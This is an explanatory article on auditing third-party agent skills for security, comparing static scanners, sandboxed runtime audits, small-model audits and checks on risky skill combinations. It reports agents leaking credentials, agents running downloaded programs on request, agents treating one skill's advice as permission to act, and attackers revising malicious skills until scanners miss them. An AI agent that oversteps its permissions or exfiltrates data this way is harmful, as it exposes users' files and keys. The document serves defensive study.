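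Warnings are far more common than that in actual marketplaces. On ClawHub, which serves the agent program OpenClaw, SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the skills. *Context Matters* (2026) found that scanners often flag different skills. Scanners also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a search of about 150,000 skills in which manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already had security checks.

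Yang and colleagues examined why detectors fail. False alarms often arose because a detector flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it. Some malicious skills got through because the detector found the harmful behaviour but rated it as minor or dismissed it in a later review. Better search patterns wouldn't correct these errors of judgement. Revising one detector's instructions improved its average score in eight of nine settings.

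### Why readable text is not enough

An inspector may also read every file in a skill and still miss a problem that arises from how the files work together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied one kind of problem, the exposure of passwords and access keys. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and searched the instructions and code for words related to credentials. They then ran the suspicious skills with fake credentials in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and three reviewers classified the results.

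The researchers found leaks in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 437 were careless and 83 malicious. This is probably an underestimate, because they did not look further at the 8,343 skills without credential-related words. In 76.3% of the cases, finding the leak required reading the instructions and code together.

A developer testing a script may add a line that prints an access key, then forget to remove it. In an ordinary program, the key might appear only on the developer's own screen. But when an agent runs the script, the harness copies the output into the model's context, and the model may repeat the key to anyone who asks. To spot this problem, an auditor has to read both the code, which shows that the script prints the key, and the instructions, which show that an agent will run it. Printing and logging of this kind made up 73.5% of the issues that Chen and colleagues classed as vulnerabilities.

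In another 3.1% of cases, the problem was in the instructions alone. The remaining fifth matches the 107 skills whose developers wrote a credential directly into the code. A simple search can often find such credentials.

Some faults are visible only to a reader who knows the subject. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated audit for medical research skills that covers scientific quality as well as security. The audit checks each skill's files, runs the skill on three to seven test inputs and has Claude score the results. One rejected skill was supposed to forecast research funding but presented made-up data as real search results. Another, for analysing genes, mixed up species.

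Two experts also scored the 75 skills in the study from 0 to 100, using the same criteria. Hou and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical and around 0 if they agree no better than chance. The correlation was 0.449 between the automated audit and the experts' average score, and 0.300 between the two experts.

These figures don't show that the audit judges skills better than an expert. Averaging two experts' scores cancels some of their errors, so the average is easier to agree with than either expert alone. Agreement also depended on the subject. It was 0.551 for skills that design studies but −0.567 for academic writing, where Hou and colleagues blame a mismatch between the scoring criteria and the experts' judgement. The two experts disagreed so much about 48 of the 75 skills that a further decision was needed on whether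 each was ready for release. If experts disagree this much, their scores are a weak standard for testing an automated audit.

### Runtime Skill Audit

Another way to audit a skill is to watch an agent use it. Suppose a skill for organising files also sends some of them away for "review". An inspector may not be able to tell from the text whether this is harmful, because it depends on which files the skill finds. Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, test such a skill in four steps:

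1. *Profile the risks.* A language model reads the skill and lists its apparent purpose, the tools it might use and the files or stored data it might affect. It doesn't give a verdict yet.
2. *Design targeted trials.* The system writes realistic requests that should bring those tools into use. For the file organiser, it might ask the agent to tidy a folder that contains a fake password file.
3. *Run the skill in a sandbox.* The agent carries out each request with only this skill enabled. If the run fails for a technical reason, the system tries to repair the setup and runs it again, so that a crash doesn't pass for good behaviour.
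4. *Judge from the recorded actions.* A model examines the commands the agent ran and the files it opened. It chooses one of four verdicts: harmless, harmful and carried out, harmful but blocked by the agent, or uncertain.

Lan and Xiao count a skill as malicious even if the agent refused to carry out the harmful part. This is sensible because a different agent might have obeyed.

The method was compared with six static scanners, which inspect a skill's files without running it. The test set had 50 malicious skills and 50 benign ones.

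| Method | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% | 48% |
| Semgrep, general rules | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| Semgrep, rules adapted to skills | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% | 90% |

SkillScanner with a language model detected the most malicious skills, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Runtime Skill Audit best balanced detection against false alarms. Its accuracy lead over ordinary SkillScanner may be 11 percentage points instead of the reported 13, because a 70% detection rate and a 12% false-alarm rate imply an accuracy of 79%.

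The malicious skills came from research benchmarks and the benign ones from a public collection, so a detector might have benefited from stylistic differences between the sources. The even split between malicious and benign skills also makes accuracy a misleading guide to usefulness on a marketplace, where malicious skills are rarer and an 8% false-alarm rate would again make most warnings wrong.

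In another test, an automated attacker revised 20 malicious skills over several rounds. After one or two rounds, the static scanners largely failed to detect them, while Runtime Skill Audit still detected 19 or 20 each time. However, the attacker was trying to evade the static scanners, so the test doesn't show how well Runtime Skill Audit would work against an attacker who targeted it.

Targeted trials are more efficient than random ones, but they depend on the initial profile. The shortened refund skill described earlier no longer includes its rule about bank reversals, so a model profiling the skill might never test a bank reversal. The skill would then behave correctly in every trial.

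### Audits by small models

Many audits that use language models rely on large commercial ones, so the skill's code may have to leave the user's own computers. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, want small models that run locally to do the job. Small models have trouble finding a few relevant lines in a large package and working out how they are connected, so SKILLLITE divides the work:

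1. Ordinary programs search all the files for security-relevant actions, such as running a command or contacting another computer.
2. The small model reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities that the stated purpose should require. A skill for deploying software may need network access, while one for processing documents may not.
3. The system puts the actions, the surrounding lines of code or text, and the expected abilities into one report.
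4. The model reads the report and decides whether the skill is malicious, considering whether each action is necessary and whether the files offer an innocent explanation.

This procedure addresses the most common cause of false alarms that Yang and colleagues found, and gives an inspector a list of specific passages to check. However, the comparison depends on the purpose stated by the skill's author.

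Ou and colleagues report that SKILLLITE achieved F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks and 0.807 on a third, which contains malicious skills from real marketplaces. Auditing each skill took between 19 and 29 seconds. Across five small models and three benchmarks, SKILLLITE always did better than asking the same model to audit the skill directly, by up to 73.6 percentage points.

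The score of 0.807 is probably the best guide to practical use, but it is uncertain. The malicious skills in that benchmark come from the study whose 157 labels Yang and colleagues reviewed, so some of SKILLLITE's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. SKILLLITE also doesn't run the skills, and its developers exclude behaviour that appears only at runtime.

### Two skills that break a rule together

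Both Runtime Skill Audit and SKILLLITE examine one skill at a time, but an agent usually has several. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, give the example of a research assistant that can read files but not use the network, and a helper for online services that can use the network but not read files. Suppose a safety rule forbids anything that can both read files and send data out, because it could leak private documents:

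| What the auditor checks | Reads files | Sends data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | yes | no | passes |
| Online-service helper | no | yes | passes |
| Both skills installed | yes | yes | fails |

The agent has both abilities because it can use both skills in the same session, so the rule has to apply to the whole set of installed skills.

To find out how common such pairs are, Wang and colleagues wrote ten rules about combinations of eight abilities and checked 1,520 skills from ClawHub against them. Individually, 651 skills passed all ten rules. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 47,075 (22.25%) broke at least one rule together.

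This count is too high because the program identified abilities by matching patterns in the code and text, so a skill that merely mentions the network might be counted as able to use it. Wang and colleagues therefore had a person review 200 cases in which a pair broke a particular rule, and the reviewer could consult opinions from two language models. After weighting for how often each rule was broken, they estimated that 18.2% of the flagged cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Their best estimate is that about 4% of all pairs carry a real risk, although that figure also depends on an assumption about how often the risks overlap.

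Even 4% could matter to someone with many skills. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, so if each skill passed the rules individually and the pairs were typical, about eight pairs would be risky. But people don't choose skills at random, so an actual user's number could be quite different.

Gandhi and colleagues used a stricter test. Besides adding up the skills' abilities, their scanner looks for a connection between the skills, such as a file that one writes and another reads. In 1,587 skills from popular repositories, it found only two risky combinations, and the researchers confirmed both in tests. One involved a skill that retrieves past conversations and another that sends Slack messages. The collections differ, and the scanner may have missed some connections, but the contrast suggests that many pairs have abilities that would be dangerous together but no obvious path between them.

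Connections between skills aren't always visible in code. In a test with 267 risky sets of skills, the scanner found 146 (54.7%) when it used only fixed rules to trace connections. When a language model also suggested connections based on the instructions and context, the scanner found 99.2%. A final check reduced false alarms from 7.0% to 2.4% but also lowered the detection rate to 95.4%.

### Do agents act on the combination?

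A risky pair of skills causes harm only if an agent uses it harmfully. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would do so with pairs that together could download and run a program. When they asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

In a control test, the request stayed the same and only the installed skills changed. The model complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials, so the skills did not cause the agent to act in this test. The agent could already attempt the task with its ordinary tools, and the outcome depended mainly on whether the model would comply.

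The control doesn't show that combinations are harmless, though, because the test only measured whether the agent would obey an explicit request. Someone who has installed several skills may be more worried that the agent will connect them on its own during an ordinary task.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, came closer to testing this by comparing skills alone and in combination in a simulated environment. They counted a trial as harmful only if the environment changed. In one group of tests, harm was close to zero with isolated skills but occurred in about a third of trials when agents combined them. In another, agents could mistake one skill's advice for permission to act, and risky approvals rose from about one in six to more than one in four. Xie and colleagues designed these cases to produce such failures, so the rates don't show how often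 the failures occur in normal use.

Their formula helps explain why the estimates from different studies are so far apart. For a particular sequence of skills, or path,

risk = probability that the agent takes the path × probability of harm if it does

If an agent takes a path in one session out of 100 and half of those sessions end in harm, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% per session. Both probabilities depend on the model, the user's task and what has already happened in the session, so an auditor can't determine the risk from the skill files alone. Wang and colleagues' count of risky pairs shows only which paths might exist.

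The work of checking combinations grows quickly with the number of skills. A user with 50 skills has 1,225 pairs, and adding one more skill creates another 50, without counting larger groups. Wang and colleagues' program compares lists of abilities in less than a millisecond for each installation. Running every pair in a sandbox would take far longer, so an auditor would have to reserve it for the pairs that a faster check flags.

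When an audit finds a risky pair, the user may not have to give up either skill. Gandhi and colleagues recommended changes for their 55 confirmed findings, including the two combinations. These changes included editing a skill, replacing it or restricting the agent's settings. In 47 cases, the change prevented the harm in all three tests and the skill still did its intended work.
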